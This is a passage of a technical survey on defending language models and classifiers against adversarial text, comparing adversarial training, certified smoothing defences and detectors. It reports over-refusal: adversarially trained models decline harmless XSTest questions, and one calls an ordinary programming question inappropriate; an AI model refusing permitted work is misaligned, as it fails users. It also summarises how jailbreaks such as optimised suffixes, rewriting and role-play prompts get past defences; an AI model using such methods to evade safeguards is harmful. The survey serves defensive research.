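Yoo and Qi also ran four published word-substitution attacks. Across two kinds of model, four datasets and both forms of training, success rates fell in 59 of 64 comparisons. This is evidence of transfer, but many of the drops were small. For example, TextFooler's success rate on short film reviews fell only from 91.6% to 90.6%. In the worst of the five exceptions, training on the variant raised TextFooler's success rate on Yelp reviews from 55.9% to 67.7%.

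Two of their results show how easily a defender can overestimate this transfer. They collected long film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the ordinary BERT, and the model trained on A2T classified 94% of them correctly. But when they ran TextFooler afresh against the A2T-trained model, the attack succeeded 66% of the time by producing new altered texts.

Character edits are a harder test for a model trained on word swaps. *Adapters Mixup* (Nguyen and Le, 2024) used four word attacks and two character attacks on five datasets. The table gives average accuracy on attacked texts for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The off-diagonal figures are averages of the paper's results for individual attacks.

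| Training texts | Tested on word attacks | Tested on character attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Ordinary and word-attacked | 65.6% | 62.6% |
| Ordinary and character-attacked | 57.4% | 71.6% |

Against character attacks, training on character attacks gained 12.3 percentage points, and training on word attacks gained 3.3, about a quarter as much. Against word attacks, training on character attacks gained about half as much as training on word attacks. These tests used datasets of texts that had already been attacked, so new attacks on each trained model might well have done more damage.

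Adding more attacks to the training data can improve accuracy on other attacks but lower it on unaltered text. When Nguyen and Le trained RoBERTa on three known word attacks instead of one, its accuracy on other word attacks rose from 60.4% to 64.0%, while its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 89.9% to 86.1%. Their method trains a small add-on module for each attack and one for unaltered text, then mixes the modules for each input according to how uncertain their predictions are. With three known attacks, it reached 69.1% on other word attacks and kept 91.6% on unaltered text.

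*SemRoDe* (2024) describes another approach, which trains a classifier so that its internal representations of ordinary and word-substituted texts follow the same distribution. The classifier also became more robust to inserted characters, which it had never met in training. Defenders want this kind of transfer, but both attacks choose their targets in similar ways, and the researchers suspect that the model may have learned the order in which a greedy attack replaces words.

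### From classifiers to language models

A language model that answers questions has no single correct label to preserve, so the defender instead wants it to refuse a harmful request however it is worded. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) describes the standard form of adversarial training for this goal. Each training item consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a safe answer. The inner loop looks for the version of the request that makes the harmful answer most likely. The outer loop trains the model to make the safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely, and also trains it on ordinary questions so that it stays useful.

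With real prompts, the inner loop takes even more compute than it does for classifiers, because the defender has to optimise a string of tokens against the model or have another model rewrite the request repeatedly. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the request's embeddings instead.

It isn't obvious why training on perturbed embeddings should help against real jailbreaks, since attackers can enter only text. Fu and Wang offer a partial explanation using a much simpler model, a linear version of a transformer (the design behind current language models) that learns straight-line relationships from examples in its prompt. They prove an upper limit on the model's error when an attacker alters the last few examples. The limit falls as the perturbations in training get larger, and it also depends on the matrix that turns inputs into embeddings. They also added a penalty to CAT that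 discourages this matrix from stretching inputs unevenly, which gave six real language models a better balance between robustness and usefulness in tests with six jailbreak attacks.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the outer loop instead. Its method, WARDEN, gives more weight to the adversarial examples that are hardest for the model. Both improvements make better use of the requests already in the dataset, but neither adds new kinds of request.

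### Covering the prompts as well as the perturbations

Models that resist heavily optimised attack strings have complied when someone rephrased the request in the past tense or translated it into a less common language. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, trace this to two separate errors: training fails to find the worst perturbation near a given prompt, and it fails to cover enough of the prompts that people might write. A better search for perturbations reduces only the first error. A past-tense request isn't a small perturbation of anything in the training set, so even a perfect search around each training prompt could miss it.

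Distributional adversarial training (DAT) is a proposed remedy that uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing parts of a text rather than only continue it from left to right. This lets the defender start with a harmful answer and generate prompts that might lead to it.

1. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, take an answer that complies with the request.
2. Have the diffusion model write 1,000 prompts to go with that answer.
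3. Try the prompts on the model under defence, have a judging program score the responses for harm, and keep the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour.
4. Run continuous adversarial training on the resulting 1,600 prompts.

In symbols, DAT minimises

E<sub>y</sub> E<sub>x ∼ p<sub>diff</sub>(x|y)</sub> [ max<sub>δ</sub> ( log p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x + δ) − log p<sub>θ</sub>(r | x + δ) ) ] + λ L<sub>KL</sub>

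where y is the harmful answer, x a prompt from the diffusion model, r a refusal, and x + δ the prompt with perturbed embeddings. The inner loop makes the harmful answer likelier relative to the refusal, and the outer loop reverses this. The last term penalises the model for drifting from its original answers to ordinary prompts, and λ sets how much that counts.

Hu and colleagues justify the diffusion model with a bound. Suppose that the worst-case loss for any prompt lies between −M and M. Let ε now stand for the average total variation distance between the prompts that naturally go with a harmful answer and those that the diffusion model writes for it. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Then

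|R<sub>pop</sub> − R<sub>diff</sub>| ≤ 2Mε

R<sub>pop</sub> is the adversarial risk on the natural prompts, and R<sub>diff</sub> is the adversarial risk on the generated ones. The proof compares the two risks for each harmful answer separately. Replacing one distribution with another changes the average of any quantity between −M and M by at most 2M times the total variation distance between them. Averaging this bound over harmful answers gives the result. For example, if M is 1 and ε is 0.05, the two risks differ by at most 0.10.

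The bound supports the general idea better than it supports the trained model. Hu and colleagues don't measure ε, so the limit could be 0.10 or close to its maximum of 2. The bound also describes prompts drawn freely from the diffusion model, but training used only the 16 most effective of every 1,000, which follow a different distribution. Both risks use the same set of perturbations δ, so the bound addresses the gap between training prompts and natural ones but not the threat-model gap.

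Experiments provide better evidence that coverage matters. Prompts written by a diffusion model succeeded on 54% of test behaviours when the target model was trained on one prompt per behaviour, and on 22% when it was trained on 16. The choice of prompts also mattered. At equal helpfulness, the model resisted 78% of these attacks after training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, and 39% after training on the 16 least effective.

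### How much of DAT's gain reaches unseen attacks

Hu and colleagues tested Llama3-8B, a small open model, on 100 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each type of attack obtained a harmful answer. The optimised suffix is GCG, a standard attack that uses gradients to choose a string of tokens. The final column gives the share of harmless but alarming-looking questions from the XSTest test that the model answers. MixAT trains on both real attack prompts and embedding perturbations.

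| Training | Optimised suffix | Rewriting by another model | Random scrambling | Repeated asking | Diffusion-written | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 0.660 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 0.464 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 0.456 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 0.536 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 0.464 |

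In the table, CAT's results on unseen attacks are mixed. Its training included no suffixes or scrambled text, yet it cut the success rate of optimised suffixes from 39% to 4% and of scrambling from 99% to 0%. Embedding training can therefore protect against changes far outside its perturbation set. However, diffusion-written prompts remained almost as effective as before, at 88%.

DAT's overall result, 36% against MixAT's 77%, is weaker evidence of a large advance on that problem than it appears, because the diffusion-written attack uses the same method that produced DAT's training prompts. The harmful requests in the test were new to DAT, but it had already trained on this kind of attack, whereas CAT had not.

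The comparison is fairer without the diffusion attack. On Llama3-8B, the other four attacks succeeded against DAT on 8%, 8%, 0% and 2% of requests, so together they succeeded on 8–18%, depending on how much the successes overlapped. The same calculation gives 13–17% for CAT and 4–10% for MixAT, so DAT shows no clear advantage on this model. On Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, the ranges are 5–8% for DAT, 14–34% for CAT and 5–7% for MixAT, so DAT clearly beats CAT but not MixAT.

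The version trained on diffusion prompts without embedding perturbations resisted the diffusion attack better than DAT did. That attack succeeded 23% of the time, but random scrambling still worked on 88% of requests. Each half of DAT's training defends mainly against its own kind of attack, and DAT does well on this set because its training covers both kinds.

Adversarial training also made the model less helpful. Llama3-8B answered 66.0% of the harmless questions in XSTest without it and 46.4% with DAT. The score with CAT was identical, so the diffusion prompts don't seem to add refusals. A defender who checked only standard knowledge tests would miss the extra refusals. On one such test, which covers many school and university subjects, accuracy was 63.8% before DAT and 63.9% after.

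### A stronger attacker and a newer defence

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) later retested the released DAT models. At least one attack succeeded on 47% of requests to the Llama model and 44% to the Qwen model, up from 36% and 18% in the original tests. Most of these successes came from having another model rewrite the request, which worked on 38% and 35% of requests, up from 8% and 0%. The retest used a stronger form of this attack, since its success rate against the undefended Llama model also rose, from 30% to 70%. Running the same kind of attack differently was enough to undo much of the reported robustness.

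Akhondzadeh and colleagues also found that DAT had taught the models only a narrow form of refusal. When they put harmful requests to the DAT version of Qwen 100,000 times, 99.66% of the replies were the same text. When they forced the model to begin with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, it no longer refused directly. It usually broke off or produced garbled text, and occasionally it complied. Training on a fixed refusal changes how the model behaves when giving that reply, but doesn't determine what it does when its answer begins differently.

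Their alternative, adversarial self-distillation (ASD), trains the model on its own answers. One copy of the model receives the attacked prompt and starts to reply. A frozen copy receives the plain request, which it normally refuses, together with the reply so far. At each token, training moves the first copy's next-token probabilities towards those of the frozen copy. This trains the model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. When replies were forced to open with compliant text, the ASD version of Qwen refused more often than the DAT version at every opening length tested.

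The success rate of any attack fell to 8% for Llama and 14% for Qwen. Llama's training data included every type of attack counted in its figure, and Qwen's included every type except repeated asking. The test applied these known attacks to new harmful requests, so the results don't show how well ASD would work against an unseen method. Helpfulness again fell sharply. Qwen answered 84.0% of the harmless XSTest questions before any adversarial training, 50.0% after DAT and 31.2% after ASD. When asked how to terminate a Python process, an ordinary programming task, the ASD model called the request inappropriate but then gave the commands.

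## What a robustness certificate covers

The results for DAT and ASD depend on which attacks the researchers ran and how intensively they ran them. A certificate avoids this dependence because it covers every text in the perturbation set N(x). The set is far too large for the defender to run the model on each text, so the certificate's proof has to bound the model's outputs on all of them at once.

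### Interval bounds

The first certificates against synonym swaps, published in 2019, used interval bound propagation. For each word, the defender collects the embeddings of all its permitted synonyms and notes the lowest and highest value of each number in them. These ranges cover every permitted choice. The defender then passes them through the network, calculating the lowest and highest value each output could take at every layer. For example, if a layer computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the predicted label's lowest possible final score is above every other label's highest, no combination of permitted synonyms can change the prediction.

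These ranges are safe but wider than necessary. The box includes combinations of numbers that belong to no synonym, and each layer's range allows for all its inputs taking their worst values at once, so the ranges tend to widen as they pass through the network. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) point out in *SAFER* that the 2019 methods take embeddings of whole words as input, which excludes models that read characters or, like BERT, pieces of words.

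### Certifying by majority vote

Randomised smoothing works with any model, because the defender only needs to see the model's answers. The defender uses the model to classify many randomly altered copies of a text and takes the majority answer. An attacker whose changes can affect only a small share of the copies can't overturn a large majority.

SAFER applies this idea to synonym swaps. For each word, the attacker may choose replacements from a synonym list, and the defender draws from a sampling pool of up to 100 related words.

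1. Make many copies of the text, replacing each word independently with a random word from its pool.
2. Classify the copies and record each label's share of the votes.
3. For each word, find the synonym whose pool has least in common with the word's own pool, and record the overlap as a fraction.
4. Multiply together the overlaps of all the words that the attacker may replace. One minus this product, Q, is the most that any label's share can change.
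5. Issue a certificate if the leading label is ahead of the runner-up by more than 2Q, since the leader could lose Q and the runner-up could gain it.

An attacker who replaces "beautiful" with "gorgeous" also changes the pool of words that the defender draws from. If the two pools overlap by 95%, the swap affects at most 5% of the draws. If three words in a review have synonyms, with overlaps of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, the product is 0.77 and Q is 0.23. The leading label must then be ahead by more than 46 percentage points, so a vote of 74% to 26% is enough.

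Ye and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test texts that a model both classifies correctly and certifies. They allowed attackers to replace every word in a text. On long film reviews, BERT with SAFER reached 87.4%, whereas TextFooler cut an ordinary BERT model's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. The 87.4% holds against any attack program, as long as every replacement comes from the synonym list. On a simpler network that interval bounds can also certify, SAFER certified 81.2% of film reviews, against 79.7% for the better of the two interval methods. On Amazon reviews, SAFER certified only 24.9%, and the interval methods certified 14.0% and 12.4%.

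### A masking certificate, worked through

Random masking doesn't require a synonym list. The defender replaces most of the words in each copy of the text with a blank symbol, and the model classifies the copy from the words that remain. An attacker may replace a word with anything, but the replacement affects only the copies in which it is visible.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that needs only counting. In the proof, the text has n words, each copy keeps s of them, and the attacker alters d of the n words.

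1. Use the same random choice of visible words for the original text and the altered one.
2. If that choice includes no altered word, the two copies are identical and receive the same label.
3. There are C(n,s) ways to choose the visible words, and C(n−d,s) of them avoid every altered word. A copy therefore includes an altered word with probability Δ = 1 − C(n−d,s)/C(n,s).
4. Only those copies can change their votes, so no label's share can change by more than Δ.

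With two labels, the leading label keeps its majority if its share of the vote is above 0.5 + Δ. The table applies this condition to a 20-word review with four words kept in each copy.

| Words altered | Copies that include an altered word (Δ) | Share of the vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | over 70% |
| 2 | 0.37 | over 87% |
| 3 | 0.51 | over 101% |

This bound cannot certify a prediction against three altered words, even when every copy gives the same answer, because a label would need 101% of the vote. Any certificate of this kind requires more than half of the copies to be free of altered words. An attack that alters three words may still fail, but the defender has no proof that it will.

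Hiding more of the text can extend the certificate to more altered words. If each copy keeps two words instead of four, the bound can cover up to five altered words, but the model then has to classify a 20-word review from two of its words.

The defender must also estimate the vote shares from a sample. If the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 copies positive, a 95% confidence interval for the true share starts at about 88%, which is enough to certify two altered words. With 880 positive votes, the interval starts at about 86%, which isn't enough, even though the observed share of 88% is above the threshold. A smoothing certificate therefore holds with a stated confidence, usually 95% or more.

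### Adding insertions and deletions

A masking certificate covers only word substitutions. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that an attacker can void it by inserting a single word. Their method covers texts within a given edit distance, which is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another.

CERT-ED deletes words at random instead of blanking them. Suppose each word disappears from a copy with probability p, and an attacker has substituted r words. All r substitutes disappear from a copy with probability p<sup>r</sup>, and what remains could equally have come from the original text. Each label's share can therefore change by at most 1 − p<sup>r</sup>. Let μ₁ be a lower confidence limit on the leader's share and μ₂ an upper limit on the runner-up's. The leader stays ahead if μ₁ − μ₂ is greater than 2(1 − p<sup>r</sup>),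 and solving for r gives

r = ⌊log<sub>p</sub>(1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Huang and colleagues show that substitutions are the worst case, so the formula covers any mixture of r edits. With 90% of the words deleted and a vote of 95% to 5%, it gives 5.7, which rounds down to five edits. With 50% deleted, even a unanimous vote can't certify one edit, because a finite sample never proves that the true lead is the full 100 points.

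The next table compares CERT-ED with RanMASK, a random-masking method, at the same rate of deletion or masking. The underlying model is RoBERTa, and accuracy is measured on unaltered texts.

| Texts (average words) | Words removed | Ordinary accuracy | RanMASK accuracy | CERT-ED accuracy | Median changes certified, RanMASK / CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (38) | 80% | 94.8% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 2 / 2 |
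| Film reviews (231) | 90% | 93.5% | 86.9% | 88.3% | 2 / 2 |
| Spam (228) | 90% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 6 / 6 |
| Unreliable news (270) | 90% | 99.2% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 6 / 6 |
| Satirical news (385) | 95% | 94.2% | 90.1% | 92.1% | 7 / 8 |

RanMASK's certificates cover substitutions, while CERT-ED's cover edits of any kind, so the same number of changes is a wider guarantee from CERT-ED. Film reviews lose the most accuracy and get small certificates despite their length. Huang and colleagues suggest the reason is that a review's sentiment can depend on a single word, such as "not", while clues to fake news appear throughout the text.

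### Attacks outside the set

Whether a certificate covers a new attack depends on how the defender defined the set of allowed changes. The misspelling "beuatiful" is not on SAFER's synonym list, so swapping two letters puts a review outside its guarantee. Ye and colleagues leave such out-of-list attacks to future work. CERT-ED treats the same misspelling as one substituted word, so a certificate for two edits covers it even if the defender did not anticipate misspellings.

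But two edits is a small allowance. At the rates it replaced words when attacking BERT, TextFooler would change about 14 words in a film review of average length and about 8 in a news item. Paraphrasing takes more edits relative to the text's length. Turning the nine-word film review at the start of the report into its paraphrase takes 11 word edits.

The number of texts a certificate covers can make it look broader than it is. CERT-ED's median certificate for satirical news covers at least 10<sup>54</sup> texts. Nearly all of them are the original article with a few arbitrary words inserted or substituted from a vocabulary of 50,265. An attacker would have no reason to send these texts, and the certificate does not cover an ordinary rewrite of the article.

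Smoothing can still help where the proof no longer applies. Huang and colleagues ran TextFooler against their models with 90% of words deleted. Under attack, CERT-ED classified 54.0% of film reviews and 56.1% of news items correctly, compared with 8.0% and 22.1% for the ordinary model. Like the results for adversarial training, these figures measure accuracy against one attack program, and a better attack could lower them.

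### Certified mistakes

A certificate guarantees that the answer won't change, whether or not it is right, because the formulas above use vote shares but not the correct label. The spam filter in the discussion of distribution shift misclassified 30% of invoices. Suppose it used CERT-ED with 90% deletion and classified 95% of the copies of a genuine invoice as spam. It would certify the verdict "spam" against any five edits, so the sender couldn't get the invoice through by changing five words. If invoices became more common, the filter would make more of these certified errors, but the average number of certified edits might not fall.

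Certified accuracy leaves out certified wrong answers because it counts only correct predictions. But measuring it requires labels, and the texts in these studies came from the same datasets as the training texts. An operator who moves the filter to a new kind of mail can compute the certificates immediately but needs newly labelled messages to find out how many are for wrong answers. The image classifiers that Alhamoud and colleagues studied kept their certified robustness in new domains, so a move doesn't always reduce it.

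Even on familiar texts, an edit can change the meaning and make the unchanged answer wrong. Adding "not" to a favourable review is one edit, so a certificate that covers one edit to that review proves that the classifier will still call it favourable with the word added. Huang and colleagues accept that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks, such as sentiment analysis. Limiting edits to a synonym list reduces this problem, but only by shrinking the set of edited texts that the certificate covers.

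### The cost of a larger set

To certify more edits, a defender has to delete more of each text. The table gives CERT-ED's accuracy on unaltered texts, followed by the median number of edits it certifies.

| Words deleted | News topics | Film reviews | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.8% / 0 | 94.3% / 0 | 98.2% / 0 |
| 80% | 93.3% / 2 | 89.6% / 1 | 97.8% / 3 |
| 90% | 91.7% / 3 | 88.3% / 2 | 97.8% / 6 |
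| 95% | 87.8% / 3 | 85.6% / 3 | 97.8% / 10 |
| 99% | 25.1% / 0 | 68.0% / 6 | 84.2% / 25 |

Results on spam barely worsen until the last row. News items average 38 words, and at 99% deletion about two thirds of the copies of an item that length contain no words. The model then does no better than guessing among four topics, and no certificates remain because no label leads the vote by much.

SAFER has a similar trade-off in the size of its sampling pools. When Ye and colleagues raised the maximum pool size from 100 words to 1,000, accuracy on unaltered film reviews fell from 88.1% to 67.5%, and certified accuracy fell from 81.2% to 65.1%. Lowering the maximum to 20 words left accuracy on unaltered reviews almost unchanged at 88.5% but reduced certified accuracy to 65.6%, because smaller pools overlap less.

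A defender therefore can't prepare for unknown attacks just by certifying a set large enough to contain them. To cover free paraphrase with these methods, the vote across copies would have to stay the same even if nearly every word were replaced. That would require hiding so much of the text in each copy that almost nothing would be left to classify.

### Jailbreak certificates depend on the attack

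The best-known certified defences against jailbreaks were designed for harmful requests with an added string of tokens. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on these strings being fragile. Changing 10% of the characters in an optimised suffix could cut the attack's success rate below 1%. The defence doesn't need to know where the suffix is.

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a share q of the characters in each.
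2. Have the language model answer every copy, and have a judging program decide which answers are harmful.
3. If more than half are harmful, return one of the harmful answers. Otherwise return one of the harmless ones.

The certificate assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, which means that the attack fails if k or more characters of the suffix change, and works otherwise. Let α be the probability that one altered copy defeats the attack. The whole defence then succeeds with probability

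Σ<sub>t=⌈N/2⌉</sub><sup>N</sup> C(N,t) α<sup>t</sup> (1 − α)<sup>N−t</sup>

which is the chance that at least half of the N copies defeat it. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24 at random. On average 10 of the changes fall in the suffix, and at least six do so with probability 0.98. If k is 6, α is therefore about 0.98, and a vote among ten copies almost never fails.

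SmoothLLM gives a weaker guarantee than a masking certificate. With masking, the defender counts the votes for the text in hand, and the result holds for every alteration in the set. But SmoothLLM's guarantee requires the defender to know k, which is a property of the attack. Robey and colleagues call k-instability a simplifying assumption. A fluent prompt that wraps a harmful request in a story may have no small k, since a few misspellings don't stop a reader or a model from following the story.

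*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the vote with an exhaustive check called Erase-and-Check. A safety filter examines the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. The defence blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker adds a suffix of 15 tokens and d is 20, one of the versions is the original harmful request. The detection rate on attacked prompts therefore can't be lower than the filter's detection rate on the same harmful prompts without a suffix.

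Kumar and colleagues certified detection of 92% of harmful prompts using the language model Llama 2 as the filter. When set to cover suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the defence also labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly. A small trained classifier raised these figures to 100% and 98%. But its training examples and the harmful test prompts came from the same collection, so the 100% may not hold for requests on other subjects. The guarantee covers changes to the suffix, not changes in what people ask for.

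The number of checks depends on where attackers may put their tokens. For a 60-token prompt and d = 20, covering suffixes takes 21 checks, and covering one inserted block anywhere takes about 1,200. If the added tokens can be scattered through the prompt, covering only three of them takes about 36,000. Each check also adds a chance of flagging a harmless prompt by mistake. All three versions cover only attacks made of added tokens, and only when the filter recognises the request as harmful once those tokens are removed.

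### Recent attempts to repair the guarantees

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether suffixes really are k-unstable. On two small open models, success rates faded gradually as more characters changed and did not drop to zero. Their replacement condition has two parameters: once k or more characters of the suffix have changed, the attack still succeeds with probability at most ε. For optimised suffixes on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

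success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292e<sup>−0.376k</sup> + 0.013

which falls below 5% at k = 6. In the 240-character example, α is then at least 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93. A vote among ten copies succeeds more than 99.99% of the time according to the formula, well above the 95% that Kumarappan and Mehrotra set as a target.

That figure is too optimistic if some suffixes withstand random changes much better than others, because the fitted curve describes an average over many attack prompts. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives 5% of the random changes, in which case voting almost always defeats it. It could also mean that one suffix in 20 survives all of them. Voting can't stop that suffix, so the defence succeeds about 95% of the time however many copies it uses. The defender also has to fit k and ε separately for each model and attack. PAIR, an attack in which another language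 model keeps rewriting the request, needs a larger k for the same ε. Nobody can fit these numbers for an attack they haven't seen, so the repaired certificate needs examples of the attack, much as a supervised detector does.

CluCERT is a masking method designed to certify more word changes than random masking does. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The defender then hides some of these at random, fills the gaps with synonyms, groups the resulting copies by meaning, and counts votes only in the largest group. Wang and colleagues report that this certified an average of 3.5 word changes in news items with GPT-3.5, compared with 2.8 for random masking. For short film reviews, they report averages of 1.6 and 1.2.

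Part of the gain comes from assuming a weaker attacker. The proof above assumes that every copy with an altered word could change its vote. Wang and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor γ, the largest probability that such a copy changes its vote. They estimate γ by the leading label's share of the vote, assuming that which words are visible has little to do with the label. In the 20-word example, this lowers the share needed to certify two altered words from 87% to 79%. But attacks such as TextFooler target words because they affect the label, so γ may be higher under attack than the estimate.

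The guarantee is also weaker for two other reasons. The certificate is based on the number of changes to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text, which may change which words remain after shortening. The bound also compares the votes of all copies, but the largest group may be different once the text is altered. Wang and colleagues tested on sentiment, news topics and arithmetic problems, and against two attacks on classifiers, so their results give no evidence about jailbreaks.

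*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the loss of accuracy by training a language model on prompts with some tokens hidden, so that it learns to recognise harmful requests from the remaining tokens. When the model is in use, the defence makes several copies of each prompt, hides a random part of the user's text in each copy, keeps the system's instructions intact, and takes a majority vote across the copies. With 70% of the user's tokens visible, the success rate of optimised suffixes against a Llama 3 model fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

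The paper also reports an average certificate of 14.6 tokens for this setting, which its proof doesn't support. Let ρ be the probability that a copy includes none of the altered tokens. The theorem requires the leader to be ahead by more than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof gives 2(1 − ρ), the same condition as for masking. If 70% of the tokens are visible, a single altered token is hidden in 30% of the copies, so ρ is 0.3 and the lead would have to exceed 140 percentage points. That is impossible, so the correct condition certifies nothing at this setting. The fall in attack success doesn't depend on the theorem, but it was measured only for the attacks that Cheng and colleagues ran.

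### What happened with fluent jailbreaks

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) tests these defences on prompts that don't meet their conditions. The researchers collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. The prompts use devices such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, and none has a short block of odd text that a defence could scramble or remove. The researchers tested the prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

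Besides SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check, the test included self-denoised smoothing and semantic smoothing, two defences that rewrite the prompt and take a vote. It also included a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. The table gives the percentage of prompts that got a harmful answer.

| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Mean of other four models | Mean of all six |
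|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 56.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| SmoothLLM | 38.0 | 49.0 | 1.0 | 15.2 |
| Erase-and-Check | 20.0 | 43.0 | 4.0 | 13.2 |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 36.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Semantic smoothing | 32.0 | 62.5 | 0.4 | 16.0 |
| Perplexity filter | 11.0 | 52.0 | 1.6 | 11.5 |

Neither certified defence made a clear difference. Of 600 attempts, 80 succeeded with no defence, 91 with SmoothLLM and 79 with Erase-and-Check. Attacks succeeded equally often whether Erase-and-Check erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, although the 50% setting removed an average of 198 tokens. Pratap and colleagues had predicted this for prompts in which the harmful request runs through the whole text. The result doesn't contradict the proofs behind the certificates, because the prompts don't meet the conditions of either proof.

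The six-model averages don't show how little room there was for improvement. Even undefended, four of the models refused every prompt, so adding a defence could only leave their results unchanged or make them worse. Only Phi-4 and Granite could improve, and their results got better in some cases and worse in others.

The perplexity filter shows roughly how much of this movement is noise. It detected nothing in 3,000 records, yet the mean success rate with the filter was 11.5%, 1.8 points below the rate with no defence. With SmoothLLM, the rate rose by the same amount. On Phi-4 and Granite together, the average fell from 40% to 31.5% with the filter, the same fall as with Erase-and-Check. Some of the drop may come from a separate rule based on token ratios, which Pratap and colleagues report filtered 803 of the records. But a filter can only block prompts, so filtering can't explain why the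 success rate on Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5%. Erase-and-Check is also designed only to block prompts, yet the rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% with it. Differences of several points, and perhaps more than ten on a single model, can therefore arise even when the defence has no effect.

Pratap and colleagues attribute SmoothLLM's 14-point rise on Phi-4 to random characters weakening the model's refusals, and report a p-value of about 0.03. That explanation is plausible, but they compared 30 pairs of model and defence without adjusting for the number of tests, and one or two results below 0.05 would be likely by chance alone. Granite's fall from 56% to 28% with self-denoised smoothing is large enough to remain significant after such an adjustment. But Phi-4's rate rose from 24% to 36% with the same defence, so the improvement may be specific to Granite.

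The researchers used existing prompts without adapting them to any defence, so a determined attacker might do better. For these prompts, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence. The lowest rate any defence achieved on Granite was 28%, while four models with no defence refused every prompt.

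## Detectors trained to recognise altered text

A trained detector learns from examples what altered text looks like, so nobody has to specify the permitted changes, as they must for a certificate. It may therefore recognise changes that its designers couldn't have defined. But it comes with no guarantee, and only tests can show how it handles attacks missing from its examples.

### The pipeline

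Most of these detectors are built in four steps.

1. Run one or more attack programs against a victim classifier, keep the altered texts that change its label, and add a similar number of normal texts.
2. Turn each text into features, which can come from its words or from how the victim classifier reacts to it.
3. Train a second classifier to separate the attacked texts from the normal ones.
4. Choose a threshold, which is the score above which the detector raises an alarm.

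Defenders build in knowledge of the attack mainly at step 1, where they choose the programs that generate every attack example. They may add more at step 2, by picking features that they expect a certain type of attack to disturb, and at step 4, by counting errors on the same attacks to set the threshold. Detectors that need no attack labels skip step 1.

Concentrating on known attacks makes practical sense if, as Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) argue in *TCAB*, many attackers will use whatever public program is most convenient instead of writing their own. The researchers ran twelve such programs against classifiers of sentiment and abuse, and collected 1.5 million successful attacks. Their detectors averaged 91.7% accuracy when trained and tested on the same attack methods.

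The labels in such a collection record how a text was made, which isn't always visible in the text. One attack in the collection changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". A reviewer could have written the second sentence, but the training data marks it as an attack. Crowdworkers rating a sample from the collection confirmed the original label for only 51% of the altered sentiment texts and 81% of the altered abusive ones. A detector that learns to flag altered texts that no longer fit their original label may also flag honest reviews.

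### Measuring how the scores move

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, built a detector on the idea that an attack changes few words, so each changed word must have a large effect. Their features are based on logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives each label before converting them to probabilities. Let y* be the label that the classifier f gives the full text x. The word-level differential reaction (WDR) of a word w is

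WDR(w) = f(x without w)<sub>y*</sub> − max<sub>y ≠ y*</sub> f(x without w)<sub>y</sub>

This is the classifier's score for y* minus its highest score for any other label when a blank symbol replaces w. A negative value means that hiding w changes the classifier's answer.

In an example from the paper, an attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly" in a negative film review, and the model then classified the review as positive.

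| Word hidden | Lead in the original review | Lead in the altered review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Hiding either substituted word restores the correct label, while the original review is still classified as negative when "worst" is hidden. The detector receives only the sorted list of these values, padded with zeros to a fixed length. The list doesn't include the words or their positions, so the detector cannot memorise film vocabulary.

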